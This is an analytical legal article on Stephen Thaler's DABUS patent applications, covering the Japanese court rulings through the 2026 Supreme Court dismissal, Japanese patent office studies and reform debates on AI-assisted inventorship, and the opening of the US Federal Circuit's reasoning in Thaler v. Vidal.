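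The wording of the definition does not settle whether an invention must be human work. Those who think it must be point to copyright law, which protects the creative expression of "thoughts or sentiments". Lawyers take these to be human, so the "ideas" in the Patent Act could be human ideas too. Nakayama sets out the reply that a copyright work partly expresses its author's personality, whereas an invention has little to do with its inventor's. Maeda argues that the patent system exists to share technology, so a skilled reader must be able to understand the problem and its solution but does not need to know whether the solution came from a human mind.

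How the court reads "invention" matters even though an AI invention cannot get a patent on either reading, because the Patent Act uses the word in many places, including the rules for judging other people's applications.

Suppose an AI designs a carton seal with no human inventor, and the AI's owner publishes the design online. A year later, an engineer at a packaging company thinks of the same seal, and the company applies for a patent. Article 29(1) bars the patent if the seal is an "invention" already available to the public online. The examiner would therefore refuse the application if an AI's output can be an invention. But if only human work counts, then on a literal reading of the article no invention was online, and the company could patent a seal that everyone was already free to use.

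Almost nobody in Japan wants that result, as Thaler's District Court case had already shown. People who limit inventions to human work therefore need another way to avoid it. They can argue from the purpose of the novelty rule, which is to keep public knowledge public, or say that "invention" has a wider meaning in that rule than in the definition. They can also argue that an examiner may rely on public facts that are not inventions. Nakayama illustrates this last argument with an example from an older textbook. The fact that DDT kills insects is a law of nature and not an invention, but once people know it, an insecticide containing DDT is an obvious next step. Maeda thinks it simpler to let an AI's output count as an invention throughout, and objects to giving one word several meanings without a strong reason.

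The narrow reading avoids the problem of the patent that nobody can cancel, because if an AI's output is never an "invention", any interested party can have a patent on it invalidated for that reason. However, it also makes an AI's output harder to use against later applications. The broad reading still seems preferable, even though it makes it harder to cancel a patent that someone obtained by hiding an AI's role. Examiners have to compare every application with earlier technology, and the gap in the invalidation rules could plausibly be repaired in at least two ways.

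The Japan Patent Office's study also leans towards the broad reading, though its researchers interviewed only five experts, two of whom were Nakayama and Maeda.

A related rule, Article 79, lets people continue using an invention if they were already using it, or preparing to, before someone else applied for a patent on it. They must have made the invention themselves or learned it from someone who did. A factory already using an AI's design would have trouble meeting that requirement. The experts in the study agreed that such a factory deserves protection, but some thought the current wording was hard to apply, and amending Article 79 came up as an option.

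Even on the broad reading, not everything an AI produces should block a patent. A language model can describe a chemical compound that does not exist or does not work. Japanese examiners already cite an invention against an applicant only if a skilled reader could carry it out. Nakayama finds wide agreement that an unworkable AI description should not destroy the novelty of an invention that works. It is less clear whether an examiner may still use such a description as a hint that makes the working invention obvious.

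The law also needs a rule for when an AI's output counts as public. Maeda discusses three possible dates: when somebody distributes an AI that could generate the information, when the AI generates it, and when the public learns of it. He chooses the last. Under the first rule, a company could attack a rival's patent by running an old model today and showing that it could have produced the same idea before the rival applied. Maeda considers this technically difficult to prove and worries that accepting weak evidence would defeat too many patents. Under the second, a company could have an AI generate millions of ideas that no person reads and keep them in a time-stamped archive to use against competitors.

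No company interviewed for the Japan Patent Office's study wanted to exclude a document from consideration merely because an AI had written it. But many worried about large numbers of unreliable publications, and firms in chemistry and pharmaceuticals said that in their fields it is often hard to tell from a document alone whether what it describes would work.

### Industrial policy and the 2016 report

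Thaler's broadest argument was about the purpose of patent law. Under Article 1, the Patent Act aims to encourage inventions and so contribute to the development of industry. He argued that the people who wrote the Act had not considered AI inventions and so could not have decided to exclude them, and that courts should protect such inventions as far as the text allows. Otherwise, he argued, companies would have less reason to develop inventive AI and would keep its inventions secret.

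The court agreed that no legislature had yet dealt with machines that invent autonomously. Unlike Thaler, it concluded that legislatures had therefore not decided to protect AI inventions with patents. It said the design of the patent system is a matter of national industrial policy, which includes cooperation with other countries, and that extending today's patents to AI inventions would not necessarily encourage invention or develop industry.

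To illustrate the risks, the court quoted a report that the State had submitted as evidence, published in April 2016 by a committee of the government's Intellectual Property Strategy Headquarters. The committee predicted an "explosive increase of the amount of information", because AI can keep producing far more of it than people can. It feared that if the law treated machine creations like human ones, the developers and owners of AI could monopolise a vast amount of knowledge, and people might find that AI had already created anything they could think of. According to Maeda, the report also noted that existing law gives no patent to an invention without a human inventor, which is what the court held in 2025.

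The quotation expresses a concern but is not evidence that the harm would occur. The concern also applies more directly to copyright than to patents. Copyright arises automatically, so a machine that generated a billion pictures could in principle generate a billion copyrights. A patent requires an application, a fee and an examination. A rich company could still file a great many applications, but it would have to pay for each one. The court did not discuss these differences, and probably did not need to, because it used the report only to show that either policy choice has drawbacks.

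Thaler's point about secrecy is also stronger for some inventions than for others. A company can hide a new process for making a drug inside its factory, but once it sells a drinks container in shops, any competitor can buy one and measure its wall.

The court said the harms Thaler described belonged in the debate about new legislation, along with the wider effects of AI inventions on society. One question for that debate would be whether a patent on an AI invention should have the same term and rights as an ordinary patent.

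The High Court gave no hint of its own answer. It asked for broad and careful discussion and set no timetable, whereas the District Court had suggested that a different patent term might be appropriate and had urged Japan to reach a conclusion as soon as possible. Nakayama notes the difference in tone and finds the High Court more cautious. That caution seems reasonable, because the parties had argued about the meaning of a statute, and the judges had little in front of them that would help decide how long a patent on a machine's invention should last or who should own it.

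## Would proof that DABUS could invent have changed the result?

The Intellectual Property High Court addressed DABUS's role in the invention in one sentence, in a note on abbreviations near the start of its judgment. In the court's English translation, whether an AI made the invention autonomously "is not disputed". A reader could easily take this to mean that both sides agreed DABUS had made the invention autonomously and that the court accepted this as fact.

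The Japanese original of the judgment is narrower. The judges wrote that the question was *sōten to natte inai*, "not a point at issue". The heading of their list of basic facts uses a different phrase, *arasoi no nai jijitsu*, for facts on which the parties agreed. That list includes what Thaler wrote about an invention by DABUS, on the form and in the statement he enclosed with it, but does not include the invention itself as a fact. So the court made no finding either way, and it could decide the appeal without knowing what DABUS had done.

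The State had little reason to argue that Thaler had done some of the inventing himself, which would only have complicated a simple case. It argued that nobody holds a right to an invention with no human inventor, and Thaler had volunteered that his invention had none.

### With or without a human inventor

Proof that DABUS could invent would not have helped Thaler. The High Court read the law to mean that the right to be granted a patent arises only when a human being invents something. If Thaler had run DABUS in front of the judges while it designed the container from scratch, he would have proved that the container had no human inventor, and therefore that no right to a patent had arisen.

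If instead Thaler was wrong about DABUS, and a person using it as a tool had done enough to count as the inventor, then a right to be granted a patent did arise. But the national document had to name that person, and Thaler had refused to replace "DABUS" with anybody's name. The dismissal would then have been lawful on the ordinary ground that he had not named the inventor.

The same applies when a person and a machine share the work. Whatever the proportion, either at least one human contributed enough to be an inventor or nobody did, and if someone did, the form must name that person. Germany's Federal Court of Justice likewise requires applicants who used AI to name a human inventor, according to *ドイツ連邦通常裁判所、人工知能「DABUS」を発明者とする特許出願について判決* (2024), a summary by JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency.

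The application fails whether DABUS or a human made the invention. Thaler could have truthfully corrected it only if the inventor was human, by entering that person's name before the deadline and, if the inventor was someone other than him, acquiring the right from them.

The courts never reached the question of what DABUS could do, because it would have mattered only if Thaler had first won on the law. If applicants could leave the inventor's name blank for an AI invention, the patent office would have to decide whether to believe that an AI had made it, and would need some way to check.

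### What DABUS is said to do

DABUS is short for "Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience", according to SOFTIC's seminar slides *DABUS事件* (2024). Despite the name, the patent application did not depend on DABUS being sentient, because a machine does not have to be sentient to invent. The outcome of the Japanese case did not depend on it either.

Thaler describes DABUS as a large collection of small neural networks, each holding some related memories, such as words or images. Controlled random disturbances make the networks connect and disconnect. Some of them link into a chain that represents an idea, and other networks attach to the chain to represent the idea's consequences. If those consequences are important enough, the system strengthens the chain so that it lasts. Otherwise the chain fades and others form. Thaler's earlier design, the Creativity Machine, used one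 network to produce ideas under random disturbance and a second to judge them.

This account describes a mechanism but does not establish who invented the container. To check that, one would want a record of the particular run showing what Thaler put in, what came out, and who turned the output into a patent claim about fractal walls. Proof that DABUS can invent would not settle the question either, since a machine capable of inventing could still have had a good deal of human help with this invention.

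Sceptics have focused on the human contribution. Kidana suspects, from Thaler's research record, that Thaler devised the inventions himself. Nakayama reports that most commentators doubt whether any AI has yet invented something without human involvement, and cites the German court, which knew of no system that searches for technical solutions without human preparation or influence. Every AI system has had human preparation, because somebody built it, so none would count as autonomous by that standard, however many useful inventions it produced.

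Nakayama avoids the problem by defining an "autonomous" AI invention as AI output for which no human qualifies as the inventor. This definition seems more useful for patent law. Under it, whether an AI invented autonomously is partly a legal question, because it depends on how much a person must contribute to be an inventor.

### Who the human inventor could have been

Japanese specialists disagree about how much that is. In fiscal 2016, the Institute of Intellectual Property, a Tokyo research body, examined the question in *AIを活用した創作や3Dプリンティング用データの産業財産権法上の保護の在り方に関する調査研究報告書*, a study of AI-aided creation and 3D-printing data. The institute listed three things that could point to a human inventor: setting the problem, choosing among candidate solutions, and evaluating whether a solution works. It left open whether one is enough or all three have to be weighed together.

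If recognising the value of a machine's output is enough to make someone an inventor, Thaler was quite possibly one, since somebody presumably looked at what DABUS produced and saw that it would make a good drinks container. The courts' usual test is stricter, and recognising a good idea may not meet it.

Thaler also built DABUS, and the position of AI developers is unsettled. Nakayama describes two views. One compares an AI to a laboratory instrument, whose maker does not become a joint inventor of everything other people discover with it. The other applies to an AI built with particular data for a particular purpose. Such a system is less general than a microscope, and one could say that the inventing began when its developer built it. In drug research, the lawyer Iida would not normally count the developer as a joint inventor of a new compound, but he thinks there might be an exception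 if the AI is better than the researchers at finding drugs and its developer worked with them on the project.

Thaler fits the instrument comparison better, at least for the container. A drinks container and an emergency beacon have so little in common that he is unlikely to have built DABUS to design either. The comparison fits the beacon less well, because the application explains that device largely through his own theories of how the brain works. A court that had to name a human inventor might therefore have reached different answers for the two inventions in the application.

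Nakayama has also suggested that a fairly abstract instruction might make someone an inventor when they give it to an AI, even if the same instruction to a colleague would not, because the AI is so likely to turn it into a concrete solution. Aichi finds this uncomfortable, and it would oddly mean that as AI improves, users could do less and still be called inventors. If courts took this approach, very few inventions would lack a human inventor, and better AI would not necessarily produce more cases like Thaler's.

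### The government's 2024 finding

On 28 May 2024, twelve days after the Tokyo District Court's judgment, a Japanese government panel published an interim report on AI and intellectual property. The panel concluded that it could not at present confirm any case of AI creating autonomously, without human involvement (quoted in Jiji Press, 2024, *AI創作物「人間が発明者」*). It recommended that any human who contributed creatively to completing the characteristic part of an invention be treated as the inventor, but left room to reconsider if AI became able to complete that part itself.

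The panel's 13 members included AI researchers, AI businesses, lawyers and intellectual property scholars, and Toshiya Watanabe of the University of Tokyo chaired it. It met seven times between October 2023 and April 2024, according to the Cabinet Office's summary, *中間とりまとめについて*. It held discussions, called for opinions and heard from bodies such as the music rights society JASRAC, the newspaper publishers' association, Microsoft's Japanese company and the patent office. Much of this concerned copyright. The schedule lists no session for testing an AI system or examining the records of a particular invention.

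The finding is weaker than it may sound, because not confirming a case is different from examining the candidates and rejecting them. In its report, *AI時代の知的財産権検討会 中間とりまとめ* (2024), the panel warned that its views had no legal force and applied only as of publication. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so the finding is poor evidence of what AI can do in 2026.

### The patent office's two studies

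The patent office has since published two larger studies. The Institute of Intellectual Property completed the earlier one, *AI技術の進展を踏まえた発明の保護の在り方に関する調査研究報告書*, in March 2025. Its researchers interviewed ten companies, five AI research institutions and five legal scholars. They also selected 20 academic papers from 2019 to 2024 and sent questionnaires to law firms in the United States, Europe, Britain, Germany, China and South Korea.

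Many interviewees expected AI to remain a tool, with a human in charge of the inventing. Some could not imagine that an AI's output would deserve a patent unless a human had contributed enough to be its inventor. Others thought AI might improve exponentially as computers became more powerful. The foreign law firms pointed mainly to pharmaceuticals as the field where AI was changing how people invent. In materials research, most interviewees still wanted experimental data alongside an AI's predictions, and few expected the predictions to become as accurate as experiments soon.

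The researchers also asked how a patent owner could prove whether a human had contributed substantially to an invention. Many interviewees suggested keeping the prompts and a record of which version of the AI was used, though there were doubts about the cost and how well this would work. Anyone testing Thaler's account of DABUS would need records of this kind.

Mitsubishi UFJ Research and Consulting carried out the fiscal 2025 study for the Japan Patent Office's March 2026 report. Between June and September 2025, it interviewed 11 organisations that use AI in research, inventing or patent work: four in electrical goods and telecommunications, two carmakers, two drug companies, an electronic equipment maker, a chemical company and a research institute.

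Four of the 11 organisations wanted patent protection for inventions that an AI makes autonomously, and four opposed it. The researchers did not count as supporters those that said only that the office would have to protect such inventions because nobody could tell them apart from others. Drug companies worried that they could not recover the cost of testing a compound if an AI had found it unaided. Some electronics and telecommunications firms feared that rich foreign AI companies would obtain enormous numbers of patents.

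Eight of the 11 organisations saw no need to change the test for who is an inventor. Two had not considered the question, which leaves one in favour of a change. This suggests that most of them could still identify a human inventor for what they were making with AI, or at least did not expect trouble doing so.

*AI発明の保護に関して* (2026), a set of slides on the study, divides inventing with AI into two stages. In the first, people develop and train an AI with a particular kind of invention in mind. In the second, somebody gives the trained system instructions and develops its output into an invention. People can contribute at both stages, so anyone claiming that an AI invented alone has to rule out a human contribution at both. Thaler would have had to show that neither his work in building DABUS nor whatever he did with its results counted as such a contribution.

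Both studies are good evidence of what Japanese specialists and large companies thought, but much weaker evidence of what AI can do, because they only asked people and read papers. The two sets of experts are also not independent. Nakayama chaired the six-member committee behind the earlier study, Maeda and the former judge Tamotsu Shoji sat on it, and all three were among the five experts interviewed for the later one.

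Nakayama cites 2,400 Japanese patent applications in 2023 for inventions in core AI technology and 9,048 for inventions that apply AI in some other field. These figures count inventions that contain AI, so they do not show how many inventions AI made. They would leave out a drug that an AI designed if the drug itself had nothing to do with computing, but would include a camera with a neural network even if an engineer had worked out every detail by hand.

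### Where capability enters the judgment

The High Court mentioned what AI can do when it discussed TRIPS, the age of the Patent Act, and the flood of AI output that the 2016 committee had feared.

The judges' remark on TRIPS, that AI could not invent autonomously until recently, is a little surprising because it implies that AI now can, and eight months earlier the government's own panel could not confirm a single case. The judges cited no evidence for the change. Both here and in their remark on the age of the Act, they put "invention" in quotation marks, consistent with their refusal to decide whether an AI's output can be an invention, so it would be a mistake to cite the passage as a finding about DABUS.

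Proof that DABUS could invent would have done little to weaken any of these remarks. Proof that a machine invented a container in 2018 would not have changed what governments had in mind when they concluded TRIPS in 1994, and it would have confirmed the court's view that the Patent Act does not provide for such machines. A machine that could invent without supervision would also make the flood more likely.

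Proof that DABUS could invent might have helped only Thaler's argument from the purpose of the Act. A convincing demonstration would have made his warnings about lost incentives and secrecy harder to dismiss as speculation. But the court rejected the argument because it considered those harms a matter for the legislature, not because evidence was lacking, and it would have left further evidence of them to the legislature too.

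South Korea's patent office explained its own refusal differently. It said that the law would one day have to recognise AI as an inventor, but that "now is not that time", as Jeong Il-woong of Asia Economy reported in *"Still Premature" KIPO Declares AI Inventions and Patent Applications 'Invalid'*. An applicant could hope to overcome that objection with a better machine. A better machine would not overcome the Seoul High Court's objection. On 16 May 2024, the same day as the Tokyo District Court's ruling, the Seoul court ruled that existing law accepts only human beings as inventors.

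## 2025 and 2026: the Supreme Court's dismissal and Japan's review of the law

Thaler appealed the Intellectual Property High Court's decision to the Supreme Court of Japan. The Supreme Court's Second Petty Bench, with Justice Kazumi Okamura presiding, dismissed his final appeal on 4 March 2026. The lower courts had left the question of new rules to the legislature, and a government subcommittee was already working on it.

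### What the Supreme Court decided

The High Court held that patent law recognises only humans as inventors. The Supreme Court's dismissal probably decided much less, because of the way cases reach that court, but some press coverage made it sound like a ruling on inventorship. News Express, a Nigerian site carrying a report by the Turkish agency Anadolu, attributed the High Court's holding to the Supreme Court.

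Japan's Code of Civil Procedure, which also covers appeals in suits against the government, provides two routes to the Supreme Court. Under Article 312, a losing party can bring a final appeal (*jōkoku*) as of right, but only on the grounds that the judgment violates the Constitution or that the lower court made one of a few grave procedural errors, such as giving contradictory reasons. A party that argues instead that the lower court misread an ordinary statute has to file a petition for acceptance under Article 318. The Supreme Court has discretion to accept such a case if the judgment conflicts with precedent or raises an important question of legal interpretation.

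The normal way to ask the Supreme Court whether the Patent Act requires a human inventor was a petition, because the question concerns an ordinary statute. SOFTIC's Japanese notice, however, describes the decision as an order (*kettei*) dismissing a final appeal, not a judgment (*hanketsu*). Article 317 allows such an order when the stated grounds clearly fall outside Article 312. These orders usually consist of a few stock sentences, and SOFTIC reports no reasons about DABUS or inventors. On this reading, the order means that Thaler raised no proper ground for a final appeal, not that the justices endorsed the High Court's interpretation of the Patent Act.

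Thaler had a constitutional argument, since he had complained of unequal treatment in the High Court. But the Supreme Court regularly finds that constitutional complaints are really about how to read a statute. Litigants also often file a petition alongside a final appeal. The High Court's judgment became final, so if Thaler filed one, the Supreme Court must have declined it, which is also not a ruling on the merits.

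The Supreme Court can also set a judgment aside on its own initiative for a clear legal error that affected the result. It did not do so here, which is some evidence, though not very strong, that the justices saw no obvious mistake.

This does not help Thaler, whose application stays dismissed, but it matters for later cases, where the leading authority is the High Court's judgment rather than a Supreme Court precedent. That judgment still carries a lot of weight because, under Article 318, a high court's appellate judgment counts as precedent when there is none from the Supreme Court. A court that departed from it would therefore give the losing side a ground for a petition. The Supreme Court can still decide the question if someone brings it a suitable case.

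### The patent office's proposals of June 2025

The Patent System Subcommittee advises the Japanese government on changes to patent law. At its meeting on 4 June 2025, patent office officials presented *特許制度に関する検討課題について* (2025), a paper on issues for reform. They proposed that even if an AI invents something autonomously, the law should not accept the AI as the inventor.

The officials reasoned that rewards cannot motivate an AI, so treating it as an inventor would not directly encourage invention. Other laws, such as the Civil Code, do not give AI rights and duties, and a Patent Act that did would cause confusion. Most people consulted in the office's earlier studies also opposed giving an AI the right to a patent.

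The point about motivation is true but does not rebut Thaler's case, because he wanted the patent for himself. A patent could still motivate the people who build or own an AI, and the patent office's paper acknowledges that their incentives need more study. The proposal therefore rules out naming DABUS as the inventor, but it does not clearly rule out a future law giving an AI's owner a patent with no named inventor. Nakayama reads the paper as negative about protecting AI inventions in general, though he notes that it does not clearly separate interpreting the current Act from proposing a new one.

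The officials also wanted to confirm that an AI-assisted invention is still an "invention" under the Act, however small the human share becomes. They proposed that examiners should not ask whether an AI produced a document cited as prior art (the earlier technology that examiners compare with an application), because this is so hard to prove. Examiners would instead consider factors such as whether a skilled reader could make what the document describes.

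The most contentious idea was a "flexible interpretation" of who is an inventor. The officials were worried about cases where a researcher finds the problem and designs part of the solution, but the AI alone supplies the part that makes the invention new. Under the present test there might be no inventor, and the office could dismiss the application. A company that used AI heavily could then miss out on a patent it would have obtained by working more slowly without AI.

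In a fiscal 2023 survey for the office, about 71% of respondents favoured patents for inventions in which the human role had become smaller. This is decent evidence of support for protecting AI-assisted inventions, but it provides little evidence about inventions with no human role, which the question did not cover.

### The test for a human inventor

Under the courts' test, an inventor is someone who actually took part in creating the characteristic part of the invention, which is the part of the solution that earlier technology did not have. If a carton seal is new because of a particular fold, the engineer who worked out the fold is an inventor, and the manager who asked for a better seal is not.

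Maeda describes inventing as a process of finding a problem, conceiving a concrete way to solve it, and confirming scientifically that the solution works. An inventor must have helped complete this process. In a 2008 case about a system for producing evidence of violations, the Intellectual Property High Court said that an inventor normally has to turn the idea into working technology through prototypes and tests. But it allowed for exceptions and recognised both the person who had the idea and the person who put it into practice.

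The test gets harder to apply when an AI conceives the solution and people do the work before and after.

### A drug found with someone else's model

Suppose a chemist at a drug company wants a compound that blocks an enzyme involved in a lung disease. A software company sells access to a drug-discovery model that one of its engineers built. The chemist describes the enzyme, the model proposes 200 molecules, and one of them eventually leads to a drug. The characteristic part of the invention is probably the molecule's structure together with its effect on the enzyme.

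Typing the prompt does not make the chemist an inventor. If the prompt just asked for a drug for lung disease, and the company put the first molecule straight into a patent application, Maeda would say the chemist had not invented anything. If the engineer had no part in the molecule either, the company would be in the same position as Thaler, with no human inventor to name.

A more specific prompt might change this. Maeda cites the patent scholar Ryuta Hirashima, who thinks that instructions to an AI rarely amount to a creative contribution but makes an exception for input that supplies the basic idea behind the output. A chemist might qualify by telling the model where on the enzyme the molecule should bind and what kind of chemical group would hold it there.

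The application based on the first molecule would probably fail anyway, because Japanese examiners generally require experimental results when an AI has only predicted what a compound does. Somebody therefore has to make the molecule and test it.

Suppose the chemist picks a dozen of the 200 molecules and has them made. One blocks the enzyme but breaks down too quickly in the blood. The chemist gives the model this result, asks for more stable versions, and tests those until one works. Maeda thinks people who work like this will often be inventors, and that proving an AI's output solves the problem can be enough to make someone a joint inventor. So the chemist is probably an inventor even though the model generated the molecule. A technician who only ran the tests as instructed is not an inventor.

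The engineer's position depends on how closely the model is tied to this particular drug. Maeda would normally treat a developer as the supplier of a research tool, not as an inventor, but would make an exception if three things are true:

- The developer designed the model to solve a particular problem in a particular field.
- The characteristic part of the invention was out of reach without the model.
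- There is a specific causal link between the developer's own ingenuity and the finished invention.

A model that the software company sells to many laboratories for many diseases is unlikely to meet these conditions. The chemist would then be the only inventor.

If the drug company had instead commissioned a model for this one enzyme, and the engineer and the chemist had spent a year choosing the training data together and adjusting the model after each round of tests, the two would probably be joint inventors. Maeda thinks that joint research makes the second and third conditions much easier to prove, and that without it a developer will often fail to qualify.

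If both people work for the same company, the company will normally hold the right to the patent anyway, and the question is whether the engineer should share in the reward for an employee invention. If they work for different companies, a contract will usually settle who owns the right, but the software company can negotiate better terms if its engineer counts as an inventor. Leaving the engineer out is also risky, because Article 38 of the Patent Act requires everyone who shares the right to apply together, and a patent granted in breach of that rule can be invalidated.

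Maeda's conditions are one scholar's proposal, not settled law, and Nakayama still considers the position of such developers an open question.

### Does the test need to change?

Several members of the subcommittee doubted that inventions without a human inventor were a real problem. According to the minutes, the Japan Patent Office's *産業構造審議会知的財産分科会 第54回特許制度小委員会 議事録*, a member named Imamura could not picture the case officials had in mind. Imamura reasoned that if the AI itself is new and inventive, its developer can patent it. If someone only adjusted a prompt to an AI that was already public, the result may not involve an inventive step and so may not be patentable anyway. Imamura asked for concrete examples of what the human and the AI each did.

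An official replied that the office was thinking of people who put considerable effort into their prompts and still fall short of the test. This clarifies whom the office had in mind but does not show that they ought to get a patent. Effort has never been enough to make someone an inventor, and it would not be enough for the technician in the drug example.

Yoshiyuki Tamura, a patent scholar on the subcommittee, wanted to keep the test and have the patent office explain how it applies to AI. He would not object if that was what "flexible" meant. But he thought that dropping the requirement that a person contribute to the characteristic part would be a major and unnecessary change. Another member, Sugimura, thought existing case law could already deal with people who write prompts or fine-tune models.

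Kudo, a member from Osaka University, was more sympathetic to developers. Kudo welcomed the distinction between general-purpose and specialised AI because it considers the incentives of people who build tools for inventors. But Kudo pointed out that developers and users usually have a contract, such as a licence or terms of use, and asked whether patent law was the right place to reward developers.

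The critics seem to have the better case. Under the present test, the drug example has an inventor as soon as somebody does serious work on the model's output, and the demand for experimental results makes such work hard to avoid. If a much looser test made employees inventors just for writing a prompt, the false naming that Thaler warned of would become legally correct, and many AI inventions would get ordinary 20-year patents without the legislature having decided that they should.

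The subcommittee's chair, Tamai, expected few people to name an AI as inventor now that the answer was clear. He thought people were more likely to name themselves after merely adjusting a prompt, which would be difficult to prove.

### Should AI inventions get patents at all?

The courts decided that current law gives no patent for an invention made by an AI. Scholars disagree about whether a new law should allow one.

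Companies spend a great deal on research with AI, and the main argument for protection is that they will spend less if competitors can copy the results. Some supporters add that Japan could fall behind countries that offer better protection.

Nakayama's main argument against patents on AI inventions is that such inventions may not be scarce. Patents exist to correct a market failure. If anyone could copy an invention for free, too few people would pay to develop one, so society accepts a temporary monopoly in exchange for inventions it would otherwise not get. But if an AI can produce practically unlimited inventions, there is no shortage to correct, and society would get little in return for the monopoly. Opponents also fear that an enormous number of patents on AI output would get in the way of ordinary business. Maeda agrees with Nakayama about output that comes more or less unchanged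 from an existing general-purpose AI. He thinks the answer could be different if a company had invested in a specific invention from the time it began building the AI, because the first invention would then be expensive even if later ones cost little.

The scarcity argument also works better for ideas than for finished products. A model can propose 200 molecules in an afternoon, but testing which are safe and effective in patients costs the same whoever thought of them. Drug companies made this point to the patent office's researchers. It is a good reason to protect the investment in testing, but a weaker reason to give patents to AI inventions generally, because a factory can test some inventions, such as a carton seal, in a morning.

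The other argument in favour is about disclosure. The public learns how an invention works from its patent application, and a company that cannot get a patent may prefer secrecy. On this basis, the scholar Hisayoshi Yokoyama suggests that the law could protect technology that is difficult to create even with standard AI, to encourage its disclosure.

Yasuyuki Echi, who wrote one of the case notes on DABUS, replies that existing law covers such technology. If standard AI could not produce it, either a person completed the invention using AI as a tool and can be named as the inventor, or somebody built an exceptionally good AI and can patent that AI. Nakayama adds that the disclosure argument assumes inventions are scarce.

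Echi's reply is incomplete, because a patent on the AI does not cover everything the AI finds. If the software company patents its drug-discovery model, a rival cannot use the model without permission, but it can read about the molecule and manufacture it. The developer could keep the molecule secret for a while, but not once the drug is on sale. Tamura answers that developers can profit in other ways, including from copyright in their software and from being first on the market. Being first is valuable in software, but probably less so for a drug that is expensive to test and cheap to copy.

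The case for a general right to patent AI inventions looks weak. It is stronger for products that are expensive to test, but a human is also most likely to qualify as the inventor of those products under the ordinary test for inventorship. If machines eventually did the product testing too, the argument about investment would be stronger.

Maeda sees no contradiction in a future law that protects inventions without a human inventor, but says the hardest question would be who should hold the right. He did not think there was enough evidence yet that such a law was needed. His article is based on a lecture from August 2025, and AI has improved a lot since then.

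### The government's plans

In its annual Intellectual Property Promotion Plan for 2025, as Nakayama quotes it, Japan's government told the subcommittee to examine the definition of the inventor for inventions that use AI, and to take "necessary measures", including amendments to the law. Nakayama finds the purpose of this unclear.

The plan's main concern was probably which people should count as inventors among developers, prompt engineers and those who review AI output, all of whom Yabe reports it names as possible inventors. That would fit the patent office's proposal from the same month. Yabe reads the plan as fairly open to AI inventors, saying that it does not categorically rule out crediting an AI and that it discusses whether recognition could depend on the AI's ability to set the problem, select solutions and evaluate them. This reading is doubtful, because a Japanese study in fiscal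 2016 had listed the same three activities as signs of a *human* inventor.

The review continued in March 2026 with a study that the Japan Patent Office had commissioned as groundwork for possible changes to law and practice. Members of the subcommittee had repeatedly asked for rules in line with those of other countries, but the study offered no ready model. Its researchers compared Japan with the United States, Europe, Germany, China and South Korea, and found that none of their statutes specifies whether an invention created with AI is a patentable "invention".

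The 2026 plan followed in June. The Cabinet Secretariat's official summary, *「知的財産推進計画2026」（概要）* (2026), presents intellectual property as a source of corporate earnings and national growth. The Secretariat's full text notes that AI raises new questions about how its output relates to patents and other rights, and that some people think AI agents have made these questions more serious. It also raises the concern that Japanese companies are slow to adopt AI. About 55% of them said they used generative AI at work, compared with more than 90% in the United States, Germany and China. Slow adoption gives the government a reason to avoid patent rules that would penalise companies for using AI.

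The plan's headline projects were on other subjects: a transparency code for generative AI, stronger civil remedies, collective enforcement of rights and fuller corporate disclosure of intellectual property (Sekiguchi, 2026, *Japan's 2026 IP plan moves AI copyright, piracy battles into growth strategy*).

The subcommittee met again on 16 June 2026, three months after the Supreme Court's dismissal, with AI and the patent system still on its agenda (Japan Patent Office, *産業構造審議会知的財産分科会 第56回特許制度小委員会 議事次第・配布資料一覧*, 2026). In an article published that month, Nakayama thought it unlikely that Japan would soon pass a law to protect AI inventions and expected the debate to continue for years.

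## The United States, 2022 to 2025

American law is much more direct on this question than Japanese law, because the US Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual". Thaler lost his American case in August 2022, almost two years before the Tokyo District Court's ruling.

### The American applications

In July 2019 Thaler filed two applications with the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), one for the lamp and one for the container. He listed DABUS as the sole inventor of both and wrote, in place of a last name, that artificial intelligence had generated the invention. US law requires inventors to submit an oath or declaration, so Thaler submitted one on DABUS's behalf, along with a document that supposedly transferred DABUS's rights to him.

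The Federal Circuit's appeal opinion, *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), records that Thaler denied contributing to the conception of either invention. In US law, conception means forming a definite and complete idea of the invention in one's mind. The inventor is the person who does this, not someone who only builds what another person conceived. Thaler's own account therefore ruled him out as the inventor, just as it did in Japan.

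The USPTO treated the applications as incomplete and asked Thaler to name a valid inventor. It denied his petition against this in April 2020, and a federal district court in Virginia ruled against him in September 2021. He appealed to the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals from the whole country.

The Federal Circuit ruled against Thaler even though the USPTO did not challenge what he said about DABUS. In a footnote, the court said that its analysis therefore had to be consistent with the undisputed facts and draw inferences in his favour. This goes a little further than the Japanese judgment, which left DABUS's role aside.

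### What "individual" means

Judge Stark, writing for a panel of three, said the statute defined "inventor", so the court did not need to ponder "metaphysical matters" such as the nature of invention or the rights of AI systems.

Section 100(f), which Congress added in 2011, defines an inventor as "the individual ... who invented or discovered the subject matter of the invention", with a plural version for joint inventions. The Act does not define "individual", so the court looked at how the Supreme Court had read the word in *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012). The question there was whether relatives of a torture victim could sue an organisation under a statute that allows suits against an "individual". The Supreme Court held that "individual" ordinarily means a human being, and that it has this meaning in a statute unless something indicates that Congress intended another.

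The Federal Circuit found no such indication in the Patent Act. Dictionaries and the Dictionary Act gave the same ordinary meaning. The Dictionary Act, a general law on how to read federal statutes, says that "person" and "whoever" cover companies "as well as individuals".

*Mohamad* was about organisations, as were two earlier Federal Circuit decisions that companies and states cannot be inventors. None of these cases raised the question of machines, but that doesn't help Thaler much. He needed some sign that Congress had used "individual" in an unusual sense, and a machine is no closer to the everyday sense than a company, which at least consists of people.

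The court found further support in the inventor's oath, which must state that "such individual believes himself or herself to be the original inventor". If Congress had meant to allow non-human inventors, the court reasoned, it would have added "itself". The oath also requires the inventor to hold a belief. The judges did not decide whether an AI can do so, but they found nothing in the record to show that it could, and they noted that Thaler had made the statements himself on DABUS's behalf.

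The pronouns are fairly weak evidence, since a drafter who had never thought about machines that invent would also have written "himself or herself". They matter less here than the wording of the application form did in Japan, because the definition had already settled the question.

### Thaler's other arguments

Thaler pointed out that section 101 lets "whoever" invents something obtain a patent, and that "whoever" is broader than "individual". The court answered that section 101 makes patents subject to the Act's other requirements, including the definition of an inventor. Thaler also relied on section 103, which says that how an invention was made does not count against its patentability. The court said that section 103 is about obviousness. Under it, an invention can be patentable even if it came from routine testing, but the section does not override a provision on who can be an inventor.

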